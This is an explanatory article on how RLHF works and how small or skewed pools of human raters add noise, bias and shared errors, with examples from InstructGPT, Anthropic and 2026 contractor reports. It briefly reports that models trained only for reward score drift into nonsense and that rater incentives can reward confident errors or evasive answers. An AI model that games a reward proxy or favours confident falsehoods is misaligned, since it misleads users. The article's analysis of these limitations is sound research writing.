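# Human ratings of chatbot answers: how small groups of raters can introduce bias and reward confident errors

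## How do people's ratings change what a chatbot says?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that computes how likely each word is to come next in a text and writes its answers by drawing from those probabilities. Its developers first train it on a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model grammar, facts and many styles of writing, including some that nobody wants in an assistant. A pre-trained model will continue a rude forum thread as readily as an encyclopedia entry. Developers therefore add a second stage, in which they show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to give more answers like the ones people chose.

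This second stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because judging an answer is easier than writing one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that politeness, tone and safety rarely have one correct form for a model to copy. Most people can still pick the better of two attempts. In an early demonstration, OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the judgements of about 40 contractors to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions better. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should have come only from a text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things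 up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Ratings help a good deal, but they also carry the raters' limits into the chatbot. A rater here is anyone who judges chatbot answers, whether for pay or on request, and a rater pool is all the people whose judgements go into one training dataset. Raters are few compared with the people who use a chatbot, they are seldom a representative sample of those users, and they often cannot tell whether an answer is true. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. They said their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values at large.

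### One prompt, from first answers to trained model

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset in which people compared answers from different chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president is. One chatbot's answer (A) named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. Another chatbot's answer (B) was just "Jacob Zuma." B is wrong, since Zuma left office in 2018, but it is short and sounds certain.

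In RLHF, both answers normally come from the same model, which is still being trained. Its developers have usually already trained it to imitate answers written by people, so that it responds to a question instead of merely continuing the text. Because the model draws its words at random, it can answer the same prompt differently each time. The developers sample several answers and show them to a rater. The rater's judgement that A is better than B for this prompt is one comparison. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by having raters rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

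Nobody can rate every answer that a model might give, so the developer next fits a reward model. This is a second language model whose final layer puts out a single number, the score r, for any prompt and answer. The score is a prediction of how raters would judge that answer. To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

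P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks A, and exp is the exponential function. If the two scores are equal, P is 50%. Solving for the gap between the scores gives r_A − r_B = ln(share for A / share for B), so if 75 raters in 100 pick A, the gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. A 60–40 split gives a gap of 0.41, a 90–10 split 2.20 and a 99–1 split 4.60. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change them.

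The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce the average penalty over many thousands of comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is −ln of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's actual choice. For example, if the model scores A higher than B by 1, it assigns a 73% probability to the rater choosing A. The penalty is then 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

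The example uses a hundred raters for simplicity, but real datasets typically hold a single comparison for any given pair of answers, according to Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. The reward model therefore estimates the share of votes from comparisons across similar prompts and answers. If raters chose the shorter answer in three out of four similar cases, a short answer to a new question will score about 1.1 higher than a long one. Generalizing in this way makes RLHF affordable, but it also means one person's habits can affect answers to questions that person never read.

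In the last step the chatbot produces answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers a little more probable and low-scoring ones a little less. No rater takes part. The danger is that the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that raters compared. A chatbot under training for score alone wanders out of that region, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that such models often ended up writing nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a charge for straying, the KL penalty, and train the chatbot to maximise

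average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π(y|x) the probability that the chatbot in training gives y, and π_ref(y|x) the same probability for its starting version. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the chatbot's own answers. It is zero while the chatbot has not changed and grows as the chatbot comes to favour answers that its starting version rarely gave. The number β sets the price of each unit of change.

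This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) as the sum that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. In words: take the probability that the starting version gave to an answer, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale. To see why this is the best the chatbot can do, put r = β ln(π*/π_ref) + β ln Z back into the objective. What remains is β ln Z, which training cannot alter, minus β times the divergence between π and π*. A divergence is never negative, and this one reaches zero only when π equals π*.

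How often the trained chatbot gives each answer depends heavily on β. In an invented example, the gap is 1.10, from the 75–25 vote, and the starting version gives answers A and B equally often. Considering only those two answers, with β = 1 the odds in favour of A triple, and the trained chatbot gives A 75% of the time, matching the raters' vote. With β = 0.5, the odds rise ninefold and A reaches 90%. With β = 0.1, they rise by a factor of 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, and B almost disappears even though a quarter of the raters chose it. The result also depends on the starting version. If that version had given A only one time in five, the trained chatbot would give it 43% of the time at β = 1 and 69% at β = 0.5. Real training only approaches these values, because nobody can compute Z(x) over every possible answer.

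Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is designed to reach the same solution from the same comparisons without a separate reward model. The expression for r in the argument above holds for any answer, so subtracting the scores of two answers to the same prompt cancels the hard-to-compute term β ln Z(x). The difference in score then depends only on the probabilities the chatbot gives the two answers before and after training. The developer puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the chatbot directly until the formula predicts the raters' choices well. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the change is largest where the chatbot's current ranking contradicts the rater's. DPO is simpler and takes less computation, but it depends on the raters just as much. For this reason, *Three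 Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), a philosophical study of what raters are for, extends almost all of its analysis to DPO.

It is uncertain how large a part people still play in training the newest chatbots. Developers now also use comparisons made by language models and automatic checks of code or mathematics, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the exact balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models as unknown.

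### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose the rater of the South African question picks A. The dataset now holds the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the reason for it. The rater may have known the answer, looked it up, liked the courteous tone or guessed. The reward model can only reward features that recur in chosen answers. These hopefully include true statements, but Lambert lists length, formatting and opening words as features that also sway raters and pass easily into the finished model. A rater who picks B because it is brief also rewards its certainty and the false name it gives.

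A rater's choice also doesn't mean that the answer is correct. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives, and sometimes every answer is wrong. If the rater had been choosing between Jacob Zuma and Thabo Mbeki, who was president before him, either choice would have rewarded an error. This usually does limited harm, since a model can still learn something from the less bad of two answers. But a dataset that contains only choices doesn't show whether the rater checked the facts, so the developer cannot give a careful judgement more weight than a hasty one.

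The strength of a rater's preference is also lost, sometimes even when developers ask for it. One early project gave raters an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but Lambert reports that its developers reduced each rating to a win or loss before fitting the reward model. In an example from Casper and colleagues, a dependable kind of answer is always worth 1 to a rater, while a more demanding kind is worth 10 when the rater recognises its value, which happens 40% of the time, and seems worthless otherwise. The demanding kind is worth 4 on average, but it loses 60% of its comparisons with the dependable kind, so the reward model scores it lower.

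*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, points out that strength still affects the scores indirectly, because people choose more consistently when one answer is much better, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns consistent choices into large gaps in score. Whitfill and Slocum answer that consistency differs from importance. Nearly everyone will choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with it, and nearly everyone who can tell the difference will choose sound medical advice over dangerous advice. The votes look alike, so both improvements get the same gap in score.

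To measure strength of preference, Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than a plain choice. A model trained on these sums predicted the sums for new pairs with a squared error 56% smaller than that of a model trained only on choices. The first model should have some advantage because it was trained on the quantity being tested, and the raters didn't actually pay anything. Still, a model could have learned little from arbitrary sums, so it seems that raters do have a sense of how much an improvement matters and that the usual format doesn't record it.

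### Noise, bias and shared error

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for who the rater is. According to Liu and colleagues, it assumes that all raters share the same preference mechanism, so any disagreement between them is due to chance. That is sometimes true, but a pool of raters can mislead a developer in other ways, and the remedies differ.

Noise is variation with no consistent direction. If two of three friends disliked a film, one of them might have enjoyed it on another evening after a better night's sleep. Among three hundred viewers, such accidents cancel out. Adding raters reduces noise in ratings of chatbot answers in the same way. If 60% of all users would prefer answer A to answer B, a majority of five randomly chosen users will still vote for B about 32% of the time, but a majority of 101 will do so only about 2% of the time.

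Bias here means the pool of raters has the wrong mix of people. If a town council asks people at a bus stop at eight in the morning whether they would rather have more buses or more parking, it will hear from too many bus passengers. Asking a thousand more people at the same stop will only give a more exact estimate of what bus passengers think. To find out what residents want, the council needs to ask different people or give more weight to the drivers it did find. A pool of chatbot raters has the same problem when its members differ from the users in age, country, education or politics, on questions where those things affect which answer people like.

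A shared error is a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. If most people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a larger or perfectly representative sample of raters will still choose Sydney. Adding raters even makes a wrong majority more likely. When each rater has a 60% chance of picking the wrong answer, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time. It helps if raters check an atlas. Casper and colleagues name common misconceptions as one source of bad ratings, and warn that raters' mistakes can be correlated for other reasons too. For instance, raters who must screen answers against a list of rules may come to favour evasive answers.

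*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) uses the standard statistical distinction between random error, which scatters labels, and systematic error, which pushes them in a consistent direction. A skewed pool of raters and a common misconception would both count as systematic error. For chatbots, the two should be considered separately, because recruiting a more representative pool can correct the skew but not the misconception.

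Telling the three apart is harder in practice because they all appear in a dataset as the same kind of entry. A vote for the Jacob Zuma answer may reflect a slip of the mouse, a pool's dislike of caveats, or an out-of-date belief that most of the pool holds. Disagreement among raters can help distinguish these causes, but its meaning depends on the question. Coyne argues that a developer can reasonably let the majority settle a matter of fact, but should measure the spread of opinion on a matter of community standards. *NUTMEG* (Ivey and Gauch, 2025) takes a similar approach with a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to discard careless labels while keeping disagreements that follow group lines. In tests on artificial data, it recovered the true labels better than older methods that treat every disagreement as a mistake. Any such method has trouble with shared errors, because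 raters who all make the same mistake do not disagree.

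## Who rates the answers, and how many people are they?

The best documented rater pool is the one behind InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in an appendix to their paper. OpenAI found about 40 people through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies workers to prepare training data. To train the reward model, they ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, an average of about 830 each. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons between pairs of answers, so the average rater supplied roughly 5,000 to 30,000 comparisons, minus any ties. One person's taste could therefore have a real influence on the finished model.

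OpenAI picked these people with a four-part test. Applicants flagged prompts and answers that might upset someone, such as violent or political ones, and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI said it asked this last question because it could not legally choose contractors by their background. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement and an average grade of 6, but they treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively.

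Testing applicants for agreement with the researchers is a sensible way to keep out careless people, who add noise. But on questions of taste or values, an applicant who disagrees with the researchers for good reasons gets the same low mark as one who clicked at random. Raters chosen this way will be more consistent, but they will probably also think more like OpenAI's researchers than the applicants as a whole did.

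Nineteen of the raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of these, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and the rest had seven other nationalities, including Albanian and Zimbabwean. About three quarters were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. About 89% had a university degree, but none had a doctorate. These percentages give only a rough idea of the pool, because 22% is about four people and more than half the team didn't answer.

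Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because it was easier to stay in close contact with a few people who did the work full-time. They also admitted that the group clearly did not represent everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. Language was one obvious gap, as about 96% of the dataset was in English by an automatic count, and OpenAI thought the true share might be 99% or more.

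Anthropic, the developer of Claude, chose its raters differently in the same year. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a pool drawn mostly from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers invited only MTurk workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification. They had also tried MTurk's general and international workers and thought the data considerably worse, but they based this on spot checks, not a systematic study.

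Anthropic's raters held open-ended conversations with a chatbot and chose between two answers at each turn. The researchers selected raters by reading samples of their conversations, not by testing whether the raters agreed with them. They guessed that people who wrote well and raised interesting subjects would also judge answers well. When the researchers checked later, the raters' choices matched theirs only about 63% of the time.

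Bai and colleagues hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for this light checking, but roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers examined only these busiest raters when choosing which MTurk workers to keep. If the same share held for all 162,000 or so comparisons in the finished datasets, each of the 20 made about 6,500 on average.

### Pool size, people per pair and the busiest raters

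The size of a rater pool can be misleading because a headcount counts someone who rated ten answers the same as someone who rated ten thousand. It also doesn't show how many people judged the same pair of answers. In Anthropic's case, normally only one person did, because each rater wrote a message, chose between two answers to it, and then continued the conversation. Whitfill and Slocum observed that having one rater per pair is typical.

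The number of people in the pool limits how many backgrounds it can include. The number who rate each pair of answers determines whether a developer can see disagreement. The share of the work done by the busiest raters determines how much one person's habits affect the ratings. Suppose a rater always prefers bulleted lists. If a thousand people do equal amounts of work, that habit affects one comparison in a thousand. If the rater is one of 20 who share 80% of the work equally, it affects one in 25.

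Statisticians have a simple way to put a figure on this concentration. If s_i is the share of all comparisons that rater i made, then

effective number of raters = 1 / (s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²)

For 40 equally busy raters, each share is 1/40 and the result is 40. For Anthropic's pool, suppose that each of the 20 busiest people made 4% of the comparisons, and that so many others made the remaining 20% that their squared shares add almost nothing. The result is then 1 / (20 × 0.04²), or about 31. This is the highest value possible when 20 people make 80% of the comparisons, and it falls if some of the 20 did much more than the rest. Personal quirks would therefore average out no better than among 31 equally busy raters, even if thousands of other people had tried the task once. The result for OpenAI's 40 raters would also fall if a few of them did most of the ranking.

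### The rater pools of 2026

ChatGPT now has more than 900 million users, and leaked documents describe some of the people who rate its answers. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real users' conversations. They read the user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and criticise a set of ChatGPT's answers. The ratings run from 1 to 7, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Under OpenAI's guides, answers should be clear, natural and suitably warm, and raters should mark down flattery, too many emojis and claims to human experience, such as a chatbot describing what it likes to do "as a chef".

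Unlike Anthropic's raters in 2022, the Lily raters did not write the prompts they judge. They have to guess what a stranger wanted, sometimes with the help of a summary of that person's earlier chats. Ouyang and colleagues saw this as a weakness in their own data, since a rater might misread what the user meant. Writing a summary first lets a supervisor notice a misreading, but the user never can correct it.

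Lily raters also don't grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. The article infers that OpenAI probably has at least one other team for that. If so, Lily raters could give a subtly false answer a 7 for its clarity and tone. How much that score matters would then depend on how OpenAI combines it with the fact-checkers' scores.

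About a week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. This much larger number comes from one internal document. Some contractors on such projects review the work of others, so not all of them rate answers all day.

Other counts also call for caution. A Business Insider article reposted by Business News Orange County (2026) gives one contractor's estimate that an OpenAI project run through the company Handshake AI had about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers. The instructions told them to invent realistic work tasks, which is a different job from rating answers. For Google, Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, reproduces part of a newspaper report that mentions thousands of raters and contracts with Accenture and, previously, Appen.

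The contracting firms give even larger numbers. Mercor, which pays the Lily raters, claims more than 30,000 experts, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* reports that Scale AI's platform Outlier claims over 900,000 registered people in 52 countries, but a person can register and never rate anything. None of these figures measures how many people judge each answer or how unevenly they share the work, so they aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 40.

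Firms like these stand between the developer and the rater. For Lily, Crossing Hurdles does some of the recruiting and Mercor handles the pay. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* lists Surge, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the other firms in this trade. It describes a video interview in which an AI avatar assesses the technical depth of applicants' answers but also tracks their filler words and words per minute. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. It isn't obvious, though, that fluent speech predicts good judgement of written answers.

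Many of the people these firms want are specialists. According to Infobae's summary of an essay by Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale University, Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States. Cardiologists, for instance, design difficult cases, check reports written by AI and rank its answers. Outlier also offered up to $12.50 an hour for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for Tagalog in the Philippines. Mercor's standing advertisement, *Generalist*, invites people without a speciality to write prompts and reference answers for everyday questions that have a right answer. The people who rate a chatbot's medical answers may therefore have little in common with those who rate its small talk, and an average over the whole workforce would describe neither group well.

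DiPLab, an academic research group, and the technical team Reversing.Works studied 35 of these newer raters, who work for Outlier in 12 European countries. More than half were under 30 and nearly all had a bachelor's or master's degree, according to La Nación. Respondents to OpenAI's 2022 survey were also mostly young and highly educated. Both samples are small, and the 35 Outlier workers may be unusual because they had agreed to share their computers' network traffic with the researchers.

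A platform can also abruptly change which countries its raters come from, for business reasons. Infobae reports that Scale AI closed its platform Remotasks in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, citing stricter security. If a developer had relied on those workers, the opinions in its next dataset would have shifted without any change in users' opinions.

### Time limits, guidelines and raters who use AI

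*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America union, provides the broadest evidence on working conditions. It draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 people in the United States who do data work for AI. More than half of those with an estimated time per task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. About 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The median wage was $15 an hour, whereas one Lily contractor reported earning over $50.

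These results call for some caution because the union campaigns for better conditions, the respondents include people who rate search results, and the survey recorded what workers felt rather than how many mistakes they made. But even if the true share of people working outside their training is much lower than 87%, it could still be a problem for anyone relying on their ratings.

Journalists have heard similar complaints from smaller numbers of workers. In 2023, six unnamed contractors on Google's chatbot Bard described growing workloads and more complex tasks, and they had to assess answers without specific expertise (Fortune, 2023). The journalist Josh Dzieza later interviewed more than 30 workers on rating platforms. According to Infobae, nearly all of them described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. A freelancer whom Bianet calls Victoria said that her client sharply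 cut the time for each task and that she lost pay for assignments that ran over.

Under a rule like that, looking up a fact costs the rater money. If an answer gives a plausible but wrong date, most raters will accept it, because they are all under the same time pressure. This pressure can therefore cause shared errors as well as random ones.

Treating raters better doesn't guarantee careful checking either. Bai and colleagues kept in touch with their regular raters and raised the pay when a slow system held them up. They also told raters that lying isn't helpful, but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The raters often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, though they could have found this out by clicking on them.

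Changing guidelines are another problem. The Lily contractor who mentioned the $50 also said that the instructions change often and sometimes contradict one another. In 2022, all 19 people who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that their task was clear, although OpenAI revised its instructions during that project too. Clear communication is probably easier with a team of 40, but the evidence here is only one contractor's complaint and the answers of 19 people who chose to fill in their client's survey. When two raters follow different versions of a guide, their scores will differ for a reason other than luck or taste, and a developer who doesn't record which version each rater used can't tell that the guide caused the difference.

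Some projects do ask raters to look for errors. A Spanish mathematician who works for Outlier told La Nación that he often writes a prompt on a given topic and receives two answers, at least one of which must contain a mistake. He then assesses each for correctness, tone, format and other criteria, and picks the better one. This is one person's account, but the arrangement is a good one because raters can more easily find a mistake in their own field when they know there should be one.

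Other raters have a chatbot make their judgements, although OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to. All three contractors Cox interviewed about this knew of the ban, and two said people had lost their work for breaking it. One said it happened "all the time". One contractor admitted to using AI and showed a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of their work. Supervisors look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and very fast completion. They may not use AI-detection programs, which their guide describes as unreliable.

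Mercor, which had employed two of the three, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI gave no detailed public reply in that report, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. Accounts from a few anonymous contractors cannot show how common the practice is.

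If raters commonly use chatbots in secret, this weakens the main advantage of a large pool. When ten thousand people judge for themselves, their different habits partly cancel out. If many of them paste the answers into the same chatbot, its preferences are counted many times as if they came from different people. Some developers deliberately use AI feedback, meaning judgements that a language model makes in place of a person, but they know which judgements came from a model, which they don't when raters secretly use a chatbot.

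A fourth contractor told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst answer. They weren't sure it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating too. The Bradley-Terry formula suggests they are partly right. Suppose honest raters would split 75–25 in favour of an answer, which gives a score gap of 1.10. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the split becomes 72.5–27.5 and the gap falls to 0.97. If one in ten always votes against their real preference, the split becomes 70–30 and the gap falls to 0.85. The better answer still scores higher, but training favours it less strongly. A saboteur does more harm when they are one of a few people doing most of the rating, or the only person who rates a given pair.

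### What developers disclose

In 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic published details of how they found and screened their raters. To learn about the pools of 2026, Cox and Business Insider had to rely on internal documents and on contractors, most of whom could not give their names. The companies' statements to users are mainly about privacy. Google tells Gemini users that people may review some saved chats, according to Tom's Hardware, and Anthropic has a page about human review. When 404 Media asked OpenAI whether it had told users about human review, OpenAI at first gave no direct answer. After the story appeared, OpenAI pointed to a page stating that people may review content to improve the models. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews chats for this purpose only when users have opted in, International Business Times reports.

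Users can use these statements to decide whether to share a chat, but not to work out whose preferences the chatbot learned. For that, an outsider would need to know how many people rated the answers, where they live, how the company screened them, how many raters judged each answer and how much of the work the busiest raters did. Raters can rarely supply these facts. The Spanish mathematician asked La Nación not to print his name because Outlier's terms forbid him to reveal confidential information, and the Communications Workers of America reports that restrictive non-disclosure agreements discourage data workers from speaking up.

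## How far can ratings from a few people be trusted?

OpenAI's 40 raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and those rankings show a good deal about what the 40 raters wanted from a chatbot but much less about what everyone else wants. Similarly, a poll that asked 40 people 825 questions each would still be a poll of 40 people. How well the rankings reflect other people's preferences depends on how much each rater's habits affect their choices. It also matters whether those choices are stable, because a rater who would choose differently next week has told the developer little even about their own preferences.

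### What 33,000 comparisons from 40 people are worth

Suppose a developer wants to know how often users prefer the longer of two answers. The developer scores each comparison 1 if the rater chose the longer answer and 0 if not, then averages the scores. The scores vary partly because some raters like long answers more than others, and partly because of other factors, such as the prompt, the quality of the answers and luck. Let σ² be the total variance of the scores, and ρ the share that comes from differences between raters. Scores from different raters are uncorrelated, but any two from the same rater have a covariance of ρσ², because the same preference affects both.

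If there are n comparisons and each rater made m of them, every comparison shares its rater with m − 1 others. Adding up the n variances and the n(m − 1) covariances, and dividing by n², gives

variance of the average = (σ²/n) · (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If every comparison came from a different person, the variance would be σ² divided by the number of comparisons. The effective sample size is the number of such one-person comparisons that would give an equally precise average:

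effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Statisticians call the divisor the Kish design effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies it to people who rate chatbot answers.

Suppose 40 raters made one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, split equally, and ρ was 0.05. Each rater made 825 comparisons, so the divisor is 1 + 824 × 0.05, or 42.2, and the 33,000 comparisons count as about 780 independent ones. If the raters chose the longer answer half the time, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if 33,000 different people had each made one comparison. Moderate differences between raters are enough to produce a ρ of 0.05. For example, one fairly typical rater would pick the longer answer 39% of the time and another would pick it 61% of the time.

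Collecting more comparisons from the same 40 raters barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 40/0.05, or 800, however many they make. Doubling their comparisons from 33,000 to 66,000 raises it from about 780 to 790, whereas splitting the original 33,000 among 80 raters raises it to about 1,530. At the same ρ, Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons, which came from the equivalent of at most 31 equally busy raters, would count as about 620.

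The true value of ρ could be quite different, and it surely varies from one question to another. At 0.01, the 33,000 comparisons would count as about 3,600, and at 0.2 as only 200. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured this kind of correlation among RLHF raters. They focus mainly on another version of the problem, in which raters at the same contracting firm judge similarly because they share a guide, a schedule and a region. In their illustrative example, 1,000 people in groups of 200 each make one judgement, and the correlation within a group is 0.1. The 1,000 judgements then count as about 48. A pool of several thousand raters from two or three firms could therefore be less informative than its size suggests.

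This limits how well a developer can estimate what a population prefers. The other 32,000 or so comparisons are still useful, because a reward model also has to recognise good answers about tax forms, recipes and Python errors, and 33,000 prompts cover many more such subjects than 780 would. Where almost everybody agrees, for instance that a clear answer is better than a garbled one, it hardly matters who is rating, so ρ is close to zero and each comparison counts nearly in full.

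Ouyang and colleagues found some evidence that a small group's preferences match those of other raters. They hired a second set of raters who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's at about the same rate as the original raters did. The test was easy, since GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, and the new raters came from the same two suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues called the experiment preliminary and wanted more work on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

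### Groups that go missing by chance

A small pool can also leave out whole groups of users by chance. OpenAI did not draw its 40 raters at random from all its users, but if it had, a group making up 5% of users would have had a 13% chance (0.95^40) of having no members in the pool. For a group making up 2% of users, the chance would have been 45%. For the 20 people who produced about 80% of Anthropic's data, the same calculation gives 36% and 67%.

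These are the odds for one group, and a large population has many. If ten separate groups each make up 5% of users, a random pool of 40 will miss at least one of them about 77% of the time. A developer would need 149 random raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a 2% group. One member's ratings also may not reflect the group's views. If the only Jehovah's Witness in the pool dislikes bulleted lists, the developer can't tell whether the dislike is related to their religion.

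Such a gap arises by chance, because another random draw would have left out different people. But once the developer has hired the pool, the gap works like bias, and collecting more comparisons from the same 40 people will not remove it.

### How often two raters agree

Developers usually check their ratings by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters make the same choice. In the InstructGPT project, two of the original raters agreed 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues considered this quite high for a complex task, and noted that researchers in an earlier project on summaries had agreed about 73% of the time. The second set of raters agreed 77.3% of the time, though they had not taken the screening test. The particular answers they judged might explain the higher figure, but it suggests that careful screening isn't the only way to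 get raters who agree.

Two people choosing between two answers by coin flip would agree half the time, so 72.6% agreement is only about 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. If every pair of answers divided raters equally, about 84% of raters would prefer one answer and 16% the other. But raters are probably close to unanimous on some pairs and close to evenly split on others. The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's raters and its researchers is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

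Agreement can be much lower when the question is a matter of opinion. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) had to choose between two filters that stop a company's chatbot from answering controversial questions. They took 50 questions on which the filters disagreed and asked 80 attentive people with university degrees whether each question called for a subjective or value-based answer. Each person judged ten questions, answering yes, maybe or no. Their agreement was only slightly better than chance, at 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The questions were deliberately hard cases and the raters weren't comparing answers, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to RLHF.

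Kraus and Kroll then drew sets of 100, 300 and 600 ratings from their 800 and plotted the average score for each question. The plots came closer to the result from all 800 as the sets grew. They warn that too small a study can lead to wrong conclusions, which in their case could have meant installing the wrong filter.

They reduced the number of ratings, though, not the number of raters, so the exercise doesn't directly show what happens with fewer raters. A set of 100 ratings also leaves only two per question, compared with about 16 in the full study, so we should expect the averages to be erratic. Convergence doesn't show that 80 raters are enough either, because a set of 600 ratings will look like the 800 it came from even if those 800 misrepresent the company's users.

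Their design gets more information from each rating than a dataset from a few busy raters does. With ρ at 0.05 again, 800 ratings from 80 people who judged ten items each are equivalent to about 550 independent ratings. That is roughly 70% of the effective sample size of the 33,000 comparisons in the earlier example, with only 2.4% as many ratings.

High agreement doesn't prove that ratings are good either. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote rules for classifying violence on television and aimed for high agreement among the people who applied them. They achieved high agreement, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, a developer could raise agreement among chatbot raters by telling them always to choose the longer answer. Raters may also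 agree because they share a mistaken belief.

### How often raters agree with themselves

Two raters can disagree even if they want the same things, because each rater's own judgement may change from one week to the next. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and had answered anyway.

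Researchers rarely check whether people repeat their ratings of chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered personal details, includes one small check. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal details and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged a total of 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68%). They repeated their choice in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had called one answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it slightly better.

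These figures are rough. The margin of error on the 68% would be about 11 points even if the 75 comparisons were independent, but ten people made all of them. The gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be due to chance. Raters could also answer "about the same", so in some of the 24 failures the rater may have lost a slight preference rather than reversed it. But the researchers had chosen pairs of answers that differed substantially, which should have made the choices easier to repeat. Because of the result, they tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

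Suppose, for simplicity, that each rater has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. A rater who sees the same pair twice will then make the same choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, which is the rate in this study. Two raters with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. InstructGPT's raters did a different task, so their 72.6% agreement rate isn't strictly comparable. Still, a good part of the disagreement between raters could come from individual raters being inconsistent rather than from differences in taste.

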